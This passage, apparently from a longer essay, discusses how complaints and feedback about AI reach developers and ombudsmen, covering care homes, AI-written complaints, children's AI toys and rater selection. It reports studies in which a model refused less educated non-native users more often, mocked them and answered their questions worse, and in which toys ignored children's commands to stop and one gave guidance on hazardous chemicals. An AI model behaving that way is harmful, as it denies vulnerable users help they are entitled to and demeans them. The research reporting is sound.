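Some of the ombudsman's other inferences are based on little evidence. Mrs Y was nervous of men, and her care plan specified female carers only. A male carer once noted that she was "half dressed" when he arrived and that he had helped her to the lounge. The home said "half dressed" meant she was not wearing a cardigan. The ombudsman decided that the carer had probably not given her personal care, and that she did not appear to have been distressed, since no record mentioned distress. That may be true, but staff who had failed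 to record bruises might also have failed to record distress.

The ombudsman also inferred that the family's concerns were limited, because the family extended Mrs Y's stay by two weeks after the meetings, but they may have had nowhere else for her to go. The home had no record of ever changing her hearing aid batteries, which the plan required weekly. If nobody changed them, she may not have heard every question that staff or her family asked.

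### What a low number of complaints means

The number of complaints a care home receives is the number of residents with a problem multiplied by the share of them who complain. A low number can therefore mean that care is good or that residents with problems rarely complain.

Suppose two care homes have 40 residents each. In the first, four residents have a serious problem during the year, and two of them complain, either themselves or through a relative. In the second, 20 residents have a serious problem, but most of them have severe dementia and no visitors, so only two of the problems lead to a complaint. Both homes therefore receive two complaints. If an advocate starts visiting the second home and half of the problems there lead to a complaint, it will receive ten, although its care has not got worse. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping complaints low would have a reason to keep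 the advocate out.

A visitor could tell the homes apart by talking to ten residents chosen at random in each. On average, one of the ten in the first home would have a serious problem, compared with five in the second. Even if the visitor recognised only 60% of the problems, they would find an average of 0.6 in the first home and 3 in the second.

National figures are ambiguous in the same way. People who pay for their own care make up about 23% of care users in England, according to *Call for overhaul of adult care complaints system* (Eichler, 2025), but they made 368 of the 3,938 social care complaints and enquiries that the ombudsman received in 2025–26, or about 9%. They may complain less because they chose their care home and are happier with it, or because they don't know that they can use the ombudsman. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman favours the second explanation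 in *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* (2026), where it welcomes a 10% rise in complaints from this group as a sign of greater awareness but worries that too few still come forward.

The ombudsman upheld 77% of the 904 social care cases it investigated that year. Complaints that reach investigation are usually well founded, but they have passed through several stages of selection, so the figure cannot be applied to people who never complained.

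Leicestershire received 342 adult social care complaints in 2025–26, about 31 for every 1,000 people using its services, a rate the council calls relatively low. It also received 442 compliments, but these were for "Adult & Cultural services", and the first 13 in the published sample are about libraries and historic sites. The council still treats the higher number of compliments as a positive sign of satisfaction. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it compared praise from office workers with complaints from care homes and concluded that its product was working well in both.

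### Routes for complaints about AI

A care home resident who objects to an AI system can use the home's ordinary complaints procedure, which at least lets them take the complaint to an ombudsman. The other routes have different requirements and powers.

| Route | Who can use it | What they need | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care provider's procedure | The resident or a suitable representative | Knowledge of the procedure, and persistence | The provider investigates, and an ombudsman can review the case |
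| Reporting tool inside the product | Usually someone operating the product | Access to the right screen | The company decides what to do |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A published account of the harm, usually a news story | Editors decide whether to list it, but cannot order a remedy |
| Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | A national authority takes the complaint into account in its enforcement work |

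Reporting tools work badly for people who do not operate the product themselves. A patient monitored by an Oxevision camera or a resident recorded by a nurse's microphone has no account to log in to. Incident databases help researchers and developers see patterns across companies, but those that rely on published reports are unlikely to include a resident's distress at a talking tablet, because it is unlikely to make the news.

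Article 85 is the broadest legal right of the three. It applies from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable, which left that date in place but postponed most of the duties on developers and users of high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A complaint under Article 85 has to concern a breach of the Act, so until the postponed duties apply, a complainant can rely on a narrower set of rules. These include the ban on systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age or disability, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

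Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, a daughter, a care worker or a charity can complain in their own name, even if they were not the ones harmed. This helps people who cannot complain for themselves. However, Article 85 has no procedure for appointing a representative, whereas EU data protection law lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them and requires authorities to tell complainants the outcome. Article 85 does not entitle complainants to an individual decision or compensation, so a complaint may help the market surveillance authority choose whom to investigate without helping the resident.

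People in England cannot use Article 85 against their local care home. They can complain to the home, or to the Information Commissioner's Office if the problem concerns personal data.

### Complaints written with AI

People also use AI to write complaints, mostly about matters unrelated to AI. In March 2026 Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the health ombudsman's office, told MPs that a caseworker who rejects a complaint may receive a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. Her evidence is published as the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026). HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes hospitals receiving letters that run to dozens of pages and contain invented information.

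Some family doctors now ask patients to complain in their own words, Pye (2026) reports in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*. In their guidance, the doctors accept that chatbots can help people organise their thoughts. But they warn that chatbots can also add untrue details, and that a practice may then have to phone the patient to check the facts, delaying its reply.

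Nobody has yet measured how much of the rise in complaints is due to AI. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that the caseloads of six UK ombudsman schemes grew by 16% to 42% in two years. Three of the schemes had noticed more AI-written complaints, but overstretched services and greater public awareness could also explain some of the growth. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaint bodies and found a broad increase. He thinks AI is a likely cause but calls the evidence circumstantial.

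A chatbot can tell someone which of the many complaint bodies to approach and turn scattered notes into a letter. Hilsenrath herself said that AI "adds real value" in helping people to complain. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who oversees EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, and the office said chatbots were sending more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Rosenbaum cites American research that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to a consumer finance regulator, and suggests that such help may be especially useful to people less proficient in English.

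A chatbot does little for a resident who is afraid of the staff or cannot describe what happened, and any complaint she does make may be less likely to be investigated when other people complain more. Suppose an ombudsman can investigate 100 complaints a year and receives 100, ten of them from people who cannot use a chatbot. If chatbots double the number of complaints from everyone else, the total rises to 190, and an ombudsman who chose at random would investigate only about five of the ten.

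The health ombudsman chooses which complaints to investigate by severity rather than at random, which should protect the worst cases. Staff score each complaint out of ten for factors such as the harm done and whether the problem is systemic. In November 2025, as demand grew, the office raised the minimum score for an investigation from three to four. Hilsenrath's example of a case that scores three is a patient in moderate pain whose operation has been delayed. In February 2026 the office considered raising the minimum to five but decided against it. A minimum of five would have excluded cases such as that of a woman who was sent home with a kidney tumour, received no proper monitoring and died. The office keeps the data from complaints it does not investigate, so those complaints can still help to reveal a wider problem.

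Scoring depends on what the complainant conveys. A short, muddled letter from a resident may score lower than it should because the harm is harder to recognise than in a polished letter. But a caseworker who has read too many invented legal arguments may start to distrust any letter that sounds like a chatbot wrote it. Those letters would then be discounted too, even though a letter that cites the wrong law can still be right about a missed dose of medicine.

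On balance, ombudsmen should accept that people use AI to help with complaints, and try to make that help less wasteful. The health ombudsman planned to publish suggested prompts for people who use chatbots, which is more realistic than asking everyone to stop. A good prompt would have the chatbot record what happened, when, and who saw it, and leave out the law. It could also have the person attach their own words, however rough, so that a caseworker can see what the chatbot has changed.

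### Finding problems without waiting for a complaint

Independent advocates help people say what they want and pursue it. English councils must arrange advocacy for NHS complaints, but Healthwatch England found that the budget for it had fallen by more than 20% in a decade. An earlier Healthwatch review found that fewer than one in ten complainants had formal advocacy support. Advocates who start work only when someone asks for help with a complaint will also miss people who don't ask. Regular visits to a home or ward would let advocates meet them.

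In the United States, federal law requires every state to run a long-term care ombudsman programme, whose staff and volunteers visit nursing homes, talk to residents in private and take up problems on their behalf. Eviction and discharge are among the problems they most often help with. Such a visitor might have helped Mrs C when her home gave her notice. However, the number of problems ombudsmen record is a poor measure of how bad a home is, because a home they visit every week will have more on file than one they visit twice a year.

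Inspectors can find problems that no resident has complained about, as the CQC inspectors did when they used picture aids and learned about the disliked food and bedroom. They can also observe residents who cannot take part in an interview. Under the CQC's Short Observational Framework for Inspection, an inspector sits in a shared room and records at regular intervals what mood residents seem to be in, whether they are engaged in anything, and how staff treat them. This reveals neglect that nobody would put in a complaint, such as an hour in which no one speaks to a resident. However, the record is still an observer's account rather than a self-report.

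Inspections can find problems in care late, as a death in Bedfordshire shows. In October 2022 a woman with advanced dementia went into the bedroom of another resident, Sheila Hartman, during the night and attacked her. Hartman died a few hours later. Fish (2026), in *SAR Sheila Hartman Improvement briefing*, recounts that CQC inspectors visited 11 days afterwards and found that staff had limited skills in supporting distressed people with dementia, rarely chatted with residents, and approached them mainly to carry out tasks. The CQC rated the home "requires improvement", as it had in March 2020, but by June 2023 rated it good in every area.

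An inspector observing the lounge could easily have missed the danger. The two women reportedly got on well, and people had seen them holding hands and chatting. An inspector who saw this would have accurately recorded good mood and friendly contact but learned little about the risk at night.

Unannounced visits stop a home from preparing for the inspection, but a single visit still covers very little of a resident's life. If a problem occurs on one day in ten, an inspector who comes on one random day has a 90% chance of missing it. Ten visits on separate random days would give a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. A home therefore needs people who visit often, such as advocates and relatives, as well as inspectors with the power to demand records.

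Visitors could check AI systems at the same time. An inspector observing a lounge could note whether a resident relaxes, frowns or leaves the room when a tablet speaks to her. An advocate, rather than a nurse, could check the latest software-written care note with her. Neither check would require the resident to know that the tablet or the note involved AI.

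## Children as users of chatbots and AI toys

Children often find chatbots for themselves, whereas care home residents mostly encounter AI because somebody else has installed it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census of technology use. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least once a week, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

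In a separate survey of 1,204 children, published in June, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds use AI. The October figure for the same ages was lower, at 65%, probably because it covered only use in their free time.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children turn to chatbots for homework and also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. In the June survey, 37% of users had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI program, according to LM Lamplighter (2026). Twelve percent said they would take a question about their health or body to a chatbot before any adult, and among daily users 27% said so. If a chatbot gives one of these children a bad answer, there may be no adult who knows and could complain.

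Children who use AI often are not necessarily satisfied with it. Only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". Children may see it as a tool, like a search engine, but a developer who counts return visits as approval would not find out what the other 85% think of it.

### Age limits on raters and users

Children are largely shut out of paid rating work. Prolific, a research platform, does not allow studies with children even if their parents consent, although researchers may recruit the parents. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* also required users to be at least 18, until the site closed in September 2026. These limits make sense because rating is paid work and can involve disturbing material, but they mean that developers rely on adults to judge which of two answers would suit a nine-year-old.

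User ratings are no better as a source. A nine-year-old can borrow a parent's account, enter a false date of birth, or use a tool such as ChatGPT without signing up, as Common Sense Media points out. If she then presses thumbs down because the answer was too hard to read, the company will probably record the opinion of an adult or of someone of unknown age.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 ratings, 50 of them from children. If 60% of the children's ratings and 20% of the adults' are thumbs down, the overall share is 22%. That is only two points above the adults' figure, so the developer has no reason to suspect that most of the children were unhappy. The developer cannot correct for this by giving children's ratings more weight, because it cannot tell which ones they are.

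With AI toys, a toy company often sits between the child and the model's developer. In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's technology, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Google's terms forbid the use of its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but PIRG found toys that used them anyway. In such cases the developer's customer is the toy company, and officially the developer has no child users to hear from.

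### Eight children and three talking toys

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three soft toys, Grem, Grok and Gabbo. Each toy, made by the Californian company Curio, has a microphone and speaker inside and connects to a language model over wifi. The children belonged to a design group at the University of Washington and played in small groups during two sessions in October 2025, with adult researchers beside them. The team analysed about 262 minutes of video, the toys' conversation logs, and the children's notes and drawings.

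Much of the trouble was getting the toys to stop. The researchers had explained that the right command was "go to sleep". Elias (a pseudonym) tried "go to bed", then asked his toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting activities until an adult helped. He and his partner also tried "Stop. You're arrested." Elias complained afterwards that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

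Nina asked Grem for a story and told it to continue, but got either silence or a question about what she would like to do. She concluded, "this thing does not work." Later, when Grem would not stop playing a song, she and two other children repeated "go to sleep", louder each time, while shaking and banging the toy. Curio says on its website that shaking a toy puts it into listening mode. If the toys in the study worked the same way, the shaking may have put Grem back into listening mode while the children were telling it to sleep.

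Some of the children's complaints were as perceptive as an adult reviewer's. When Gabbo answered requests by referring the children to Curio's mobile app, Joon and Malik called it "advertising".

Other complaints were easy for an adult to misread. Joon said he wanted to "kill" Grok, and drew it in water as a punishment. He explained that Grok was in timeout because it "did not work" and "did not listen", which is a product complaint, but a parent who saw only the threat might worry about his temper. Care home staff can misread a resident's shouting in the same way.

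Dangol and colleagues also think that the toys encouraged the insults by answering them cheerfully. Both explanations may be right, since a child who is annoyed with a toy has little reason to hold back if it never objects.

### What the company would have received

Outside a research study, Curio would have learned little of this. Only the parent controls its app, which shows transcripts of the child's conversations. A transcript might show "go to sleep" five times in a row, but not the shaking, and the company deletes transcripts after 90 days. A dissatisfied family can use Curio's contact form or its support centre, which has an AI assistant. They can also use the "Report issue" link on the *Official Membership Page* of kidSAFE, which certifies the toys. All of these require reading and writing, so in practice a parent has to notice the problem and decide it is worth reporting. Curio's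 app had a score of 5.0 out of 5 on Apple's App Store, from six ratings.

Curio read about the study and wrote in an article on its website that the children treated the toys as social beings and that responses "weren't always quick or accurate", which it called normal for such early hardware. That is a fair explanation for slow or inaccurate responses, but a faster and more accurate toy would still have annoyed Elias if it did not stop when he told it to.

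Younger children have even less chance of reaching the company. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with the AI toy Gabbo at London children's centres. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot." If the transcript records what the toy heard instead of what the child said, a parent who reads it will not learn that the child said they were sad.

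Testers have found other gaps in what parents see. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers talked to Grem and two other toys, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Alerts about risky conversations arrived late, and some words were missing from transcripts without explanation. Bondu flagged a tester's statements about self-harm for parents to review, but not the next exchange, in which it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals. The assessment concludes that parents can complain, but nothing ensures that a company will improve its product in response.

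### Children correct the toy, not the company

Children give feedback, usually to the toy itself. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged 7 to 9 design talking versions of their own toys during a summer school. The children chose each toy's job, personality and rules, chatted with it on a computer, and could change the settings whenever they liked.

The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did not behave as the child expected. In 48 of them, the child corrected the toy, reminded it or explained again. Children changed the settings in only three episodes and gave up in five, so a company that monitored only changes to the settings would have missed nearly all of these problems. The number of errors does not indicate how often commercial toys make mistakes, because the system ran on a small language model and teachers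 had deliberately included some factual mistakes for a lesson. The children's tendency to argue with the toy is more likely to apply to commercial toys, since the children in Dangol and colleagues' study did it too.

In 36 of the 58 episodes, the toy had forgotten something or contradicted who it was supposed to be. One child told it, "Your name is Will," and later asked its name to check whether it remembered. This fault mattered a great deal to children who had invented the character, but an adult rater who compares single answers might never notice it, because each answer can be good on its own.

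A developer could search conversations for such corrections and treat them as complaints. In *Tinker Tales* (2026), a study of a storytelling system, one child objected, "I didn't say soda," when the system added soda to the story. The system also asked children to clarify when it was unsure what they meant, which gave them a chance to correct it before it continued. Searching conversations would spare children from having to find a feedback button, but the company would have to process their private conversations, and 42% of the parents in a Common Sense Media poll wanted AI toys to save no data. The toy could instead count how often a child corrects it and send only the count, but then the company wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

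### Reporting tools

Older children can use the report buttons on websites and apps, but few do. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that 67% of people aged 13 to 24 had recently come across something potentially harmful online, but only 17% had reported it. The most common reason for not reporting was that they saw no need to do anything (29%). Another 21% thought it would make no difference, and 12% did not know what to do or whom to tell.

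"No need" is hard to interpret. Some of these young people had probably seen something trivial and scrolled past, while others may have become so used to unpleasant content that they no longer thought it worth reporting.

Ofcom's figures include young adults and are not specific to chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to how many reports an AI company might receive. A third of teenage users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to the Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, which summarises a Common Sense Media survey. If 17% of them reported it, the company would hear from about six in every 100 teenage users, and another 27 would have felt uncomfortable without reporting it. A child under 13 has a further reason not to report a problem, because she could lose her account if the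 report reveals her age.

### What parents can and cannot see

Parents are the obvious people to ask in a child's place, but they can answer some questions better than others. In *Can Parents Rate Their Child's Health-Related Quality of Life?* (2001), Eiser and Morse reviewed 14 studies and found that parents and children agreed more about physical health, which parents can observe, than about feelings and friendships. De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) pooled 341 studies that compared reports on children's mental health from parents, teachers, the children themselves and others. Agreement was low overall, though slightly higher for outward problems such as aggression, which are easier to see (average correlation .30), than for inward ones such as anxiety (.25).

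The same division appears with toys. A parent who reviewed Grok in Tom's Guide's *This AI voice toy belongs on your kid’s holiday wish list* loved how it made her four-year-old feel heard, but warned that it misheard young children, which anybody in the room can notice. Parents are less able to notice what a toy says when a child is alone with it. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media polled 1,004 parents of children up to age eight in December 2025. Of those whose children used AI toys, 4% said that a toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were not sure.

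Common Sense Media contrasts the 4% with its own tests, where it rated 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate. The comparison is misleading because the 4% is a share of parents and the 27% is a share of replies, and the tests included deliberately risky questions. The 33% of parents who said they did not know are better evidence of the problem with proxies.

Parents who answer for their children may also have an interest in the answer. Dangol and colleagues asked the children to finish comic strips about things that might go wrong with a toy. In one, a child tells the toy a secret and the toy later mentions it in front of the family. Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the trash. Ivy wanted an apology and decided not to tell it any more secrets. A parent answering for Ivy might think the toy was right to mention the secret.

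Curio told Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) that it designs its products with "parent permission and control at the center". This is often sensible, since parents can stop a company from keeping a child's recordings and can help if they receive an alert about self-harm. But a child who objects to her parents reading her conversations has to raise that with them, and a child who is frightened of a parent can't tell anyone else through the app. Asking parents to answer as the child would, as some dementia studies asked proxies to do, cannot remove this conflict of interest. These children need to be able to turn to an adult outside the home, such as a teacher or helpline worker, or to a charity. In the EU, a charity could also complain in its own name under Article 85 of the AI Act.

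### Suggestible witnesses

Many adults would hesitate to rely on a four-year-old's report about a toy, because young children are suggestible. Leichtman and Ceci tested this in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (1995). A stranger called Sam Stone visited a nursery for about two minutes and did nothing remarkable. Before the visit, some of the children had heard stories about how clumsy he was. Over the following weeks, interviewers repeatedly asked these children leading questions implying that he had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. In the final interview, 72% of the three- and four-year-olds in this group said he had done at least one of these things, and 21% still insisted they had seen it when the interviewer gently challenged them. Among children of the same age who had heard no stories or leading questions, 10% said so.

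Two-year-olds also have a consistent bias towards answering yes, according to *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes–No Questions?* (Fritzley and Lee, 2003). Four- and five-year-olds had no such bias when they understood the question, but tended to say no when they did not. A four-year-old's "no" to "Was the toy's response appropriate?" may only mean that she does not know the word "appropriate".

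These experiments are a good reason to distrust a toy company that asks a three-year-old a leading question like "Gabbo is fun, isn't he?", but they give little reason to dismiss Elias, who was older and was filmed describing what had just happened. In the Sam Stone experiment, the children who had not been coached were mostly right, so the finding is as much about interviewers as about children, and the remedy is to ask better questions.

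Some older children use leading questions themselves. Xiao and colleagues found that 19 of 68 children put a false statement to their toy, such as that the caterpillar in a picture book ate two pears on Wednesday, when it ate them on Tuesday. Some of the 19 may have misremembered the book. But the child with the pears seems to have been testing the toy deliberately, because the child repeated the mistake after the toy had corrected it and after a new rule in the settings told the toy to correct mistakes.

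A toy company could borrow methods from interviewers who question children for the police. These interviewers start with an open invitation ("Tell me what happened when you played with Gabbo") and build on the child's own words ("You said it got stuck. What did you do then?"). They explain that they were not there, that "I don't know" is a good answer, and that the child should correct them if they get something wrong. They leave yes-or-no questions until last. The interviewer should also be someone who neither made the toy nor paid for it. But young children often say little in reply to an open question, so the interviewer needs another way to get them talking.

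### Learning from children directly

After each play session, the Cambridge team interviewed the child and a parent while the child drew. One girl, Charlotte, drew Gabbo dancing because she really liked it, but others said they disliked being misunderstood and did not enjoy playing with it, according to Galaxus' *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*. Even very young children can therefore criticize a toy and explain why.

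Design sessions like those at the University of Washington let children propose changes as well as react. Elias, for example, wanted the toy to laugh when he tickled its toes. But adults choose the materials. All seven comic strips showed a toy doing something awkward or wrong, so Joon's drawing of Grok in the ocean, captioned "overpriced", shows how he might react to a fault but not how often he would encounter one. The eight children were also used to working with researchers, which makes them unusually good critics but unrepresentative of other children.

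Picture scales are quicker and work with children who cannot read. The usual version is a row of faces from miserable to delighted. Janet Read and Stuart MacFarlane, who developed a set of such tools called the Fun Toolkit, found that younger children tend to choose the happiest face for almost everything. Asking children to rank several toys, or to say which they would play with again, avoids this problem because they cannot put every toy first.

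Such choices have the same form as the comparisons in preference learning, so a developer could train on them. The developer might play a child two replies to "I'm sad", one cheerful and one that asks what happened, and ask which toy she would rather tell. Half the children should hear the replies in the opposite order, in case some always pick the last one they heard.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, updated in December 2025, asks governments and companies to include children in the design of AI and to protect their data. These aims conflict if a company checks every user's age to find the children among them. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 are children, and software that estimates age from a photograph correctly classifies 95% of children and 95% of adults. It would identify 4,750 children but label 4,750 adults as children. The company would have collected 100,000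 photographs, and half of the ratings it attributed to children would come from adults.

If the company invited 200 families to take part in a study, its sample would be smaller but much more dependable, because the parents can say how old their children are. The parents would need to consent, and the child should be free to refuse or stop even if the parents have agreed. A toy company could recruit more easily, because it already sells to parents of young children and could ask for volunteers on the box.

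## Non-native speakers, rater screening and quality filters

Unlike children, adults who speak English as a second language can do paid rating work, but recruitment rules may exclude them. Quality filters, which remove raters or give them less weight when their answers look unreliable, may also discount what they say. Some language models give non-native speakers worse answers, so the developer may lose reports from the users with the most problems to report.

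### How researchers choose raters

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge answers as people do. They used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or more jargon-heavy, then compared the reward models' choices with the majority view of human raters, which served as the standard.

For four of the five features, the raters were Prolific users who lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English. They also had to have passed Prolific's test for AI tasks and have an approval rate (the share of their past work that researchers had accepted) of at least 99%. Three raters judged each pair of answers.

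Participants had to be fluent in English but did not have to be native speakers, so many people who learned English later in life could take part. The rules excluded people with weaker English and everyone who lived outside the eligible area, including fluent speakers in India and Nigeria.

The 99% approval rule may also work against second-language speakers. Raters had to explain each choice in writing, and the instructions warned that the researchers could not accept submissions "lacking sufficient detail or care". Someone who reads both answers closely but writes a short, clumsy explanation could have their submission rejected. On a simple count, one rejection in 50 submissions leaves a rater at 98%, too low to qualify for the next study under the same rule. Slow readers also earn less per hour. At $1 per submission, someone who takes four minutes earns $15 an hour, while someone who takes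 six earns $10.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also filtered the questions by language. For three of the features, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and kept only single sentences in grammatical English. Someone who types "how much pill I take if forget yesterday" was therefore unlikely to be a rater in the study or to have written one of its questions.

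These rules make sense in a small study, where a few careless raters can spoil the result, but they limit whose preferences count as "human preference". On the pairs that tested jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Raters with weaker English might have disliked the jargon even more, or taken it as a sign of expertise.

An AI company's own rules matter more, because its raters shape a product. OpenAI described its rules fairly fully in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better, so a candidate could have failed just for having different needs. Hiring may have changed a good deal since then. Outsiders could judge the effect of screening only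 if a company published its screening test, its language requirements and the first languages of the people who passed.

Rater selection can continue after recruitment. Stanford's teaching slides *Whose Preferences?* describe a hypothetical AI assistant that learns to help academics write peer reviews. Its developer asks the most productive reviewers for the most feedback. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc who works 60 hours a week writes 400. The assistant learns the professor's style, helps him more and so gets more data from him. Non-native speakers lose out in the same way, because writing a review takes them longer.

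In the slides' simple model, an initial advantage of 10% grows to 40% after 15 rounds, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. A practical remedy is for the developer to first set a minimum number of reviewers from each language background, and then look for the most informative people within each group.

### An open site for comparing models

The French government lets anyone rate language models on its website compar:IA, with no account or prior test required. Visitors tick a consent box, type a question and read two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They can then vote for one answer or react to individual messages. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026.

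About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in an earlier public dataset from Chatbot Arena. The site therefore gathers opinions from many people whom an English-only study would exclude. It also publishes its data, so smaller developers can use them.

But Termignon and colleagues think the open site's users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use it heavily, and a national digital skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. People who read slowly, have no internet connection or have never heard of the site are probably scarce. So are people with a private problem, because the site may publish what they type. If its software detects personal data, the team leaves out the whole conversation and any attached vote, which removes about 5% of conversations. The rule protects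 privacy, but it could also remove a user's complaint about a bad answer to a question about her own illness.

compar:IA also cannot show how well it serves people who speak French as a second language. Only 384 of its prompts were in Arabic, about 0.1%, but an Arabic speaker living in France may well have written in French. The site does not ask about first language, age or education, so nobody can compare her votes with other people's or give them more weight. Termignon and colleagues may add optional questions about users. A single question about first language would help, although people who distrust the government might skip it.

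### The answers non-native speakers receive

Who rates language models matters more if the models serve some people worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3-8B. They put a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin while keeping the questions the same. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

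The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly in one of the experiments.

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

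Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by less than one point for the more educated one. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did worse with every biography, including that of the educated American, so the extra text itself may have caused the drop. In another experiment, all three models scored significantly lower on the misconception questions when the biography described a non-native speaker. There is good evidence of some effect, but its size varied greatly between models.

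Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when there was no biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to more educated ones. Some of the replies imitated broken English.

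A polite refusal is harder for a user to recognise as a fault than mockery is. Claude sometimes declined to answer a user, saying it did not want to mislead her, although it answered the same question correctly for somebody else. She cannot see the other answer, so she may assume the question was too hard for any chatbot and see nothing to complain about. A developer would find the problem only by comparing answers across users, as the researchers did.

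The design has two weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, some from a request for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", which risks caricature. The questions were also in standard English, so the experiment tested how models react to a description of a user, not to a real user's writing. The closest everyday equivalent is a chatbot that stores personal details and uses them in later conversations.

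### Newer models and less fluent prompts

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests people had typed in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into English of varying quality. They scored the English from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation. Then they gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5.

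Requests written in better English generally got better answers. A one-point improvement on one aspect of the writing went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the answer, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top on that aspect would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies, which is a problem for people who want help because they find it hard to organise a letter in English.

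Part of the effect may come from missing information. At the lowest content level, the translating model was told to make ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". No assistant can fully compensate when a request omits what the user wants. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, a good score that still allows for some loss. Grammar mattered little in the main analysis, and in a second one better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Improving how a model handles unclear requests, for example by having it ask a question first, may therefore help more than training it on grammatical mistakes.

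Software generated both the imperfect English and the quality scores. The scoring model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of two human raters, so they reflected only part of what the raters valued. The study also covered only the first reply, whereas a real user can explain again, though this takes more time and more English.

*Lost in Translation* cites *Native Design Bias* (2024) as earlier evidence that models respond differently to native and non-native prompts. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues tested four models with second-language phrasing, typing errors and both together, since real messages often contain both. They concluded that a model's score for handling imperfect English must be interpreted in light of the kind of imperfect English tested. A company that has tested its product only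 with typos should not assume that it works for second-language speakers.

Users could instead write in their first language. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 on Persian and English versions of engineering questions. It found no detectable overall difference between the languages, and for three of the models any gap was within five percentage points. The result is encouraging for Persian speakers, although exam questions full of equations are an easy case.

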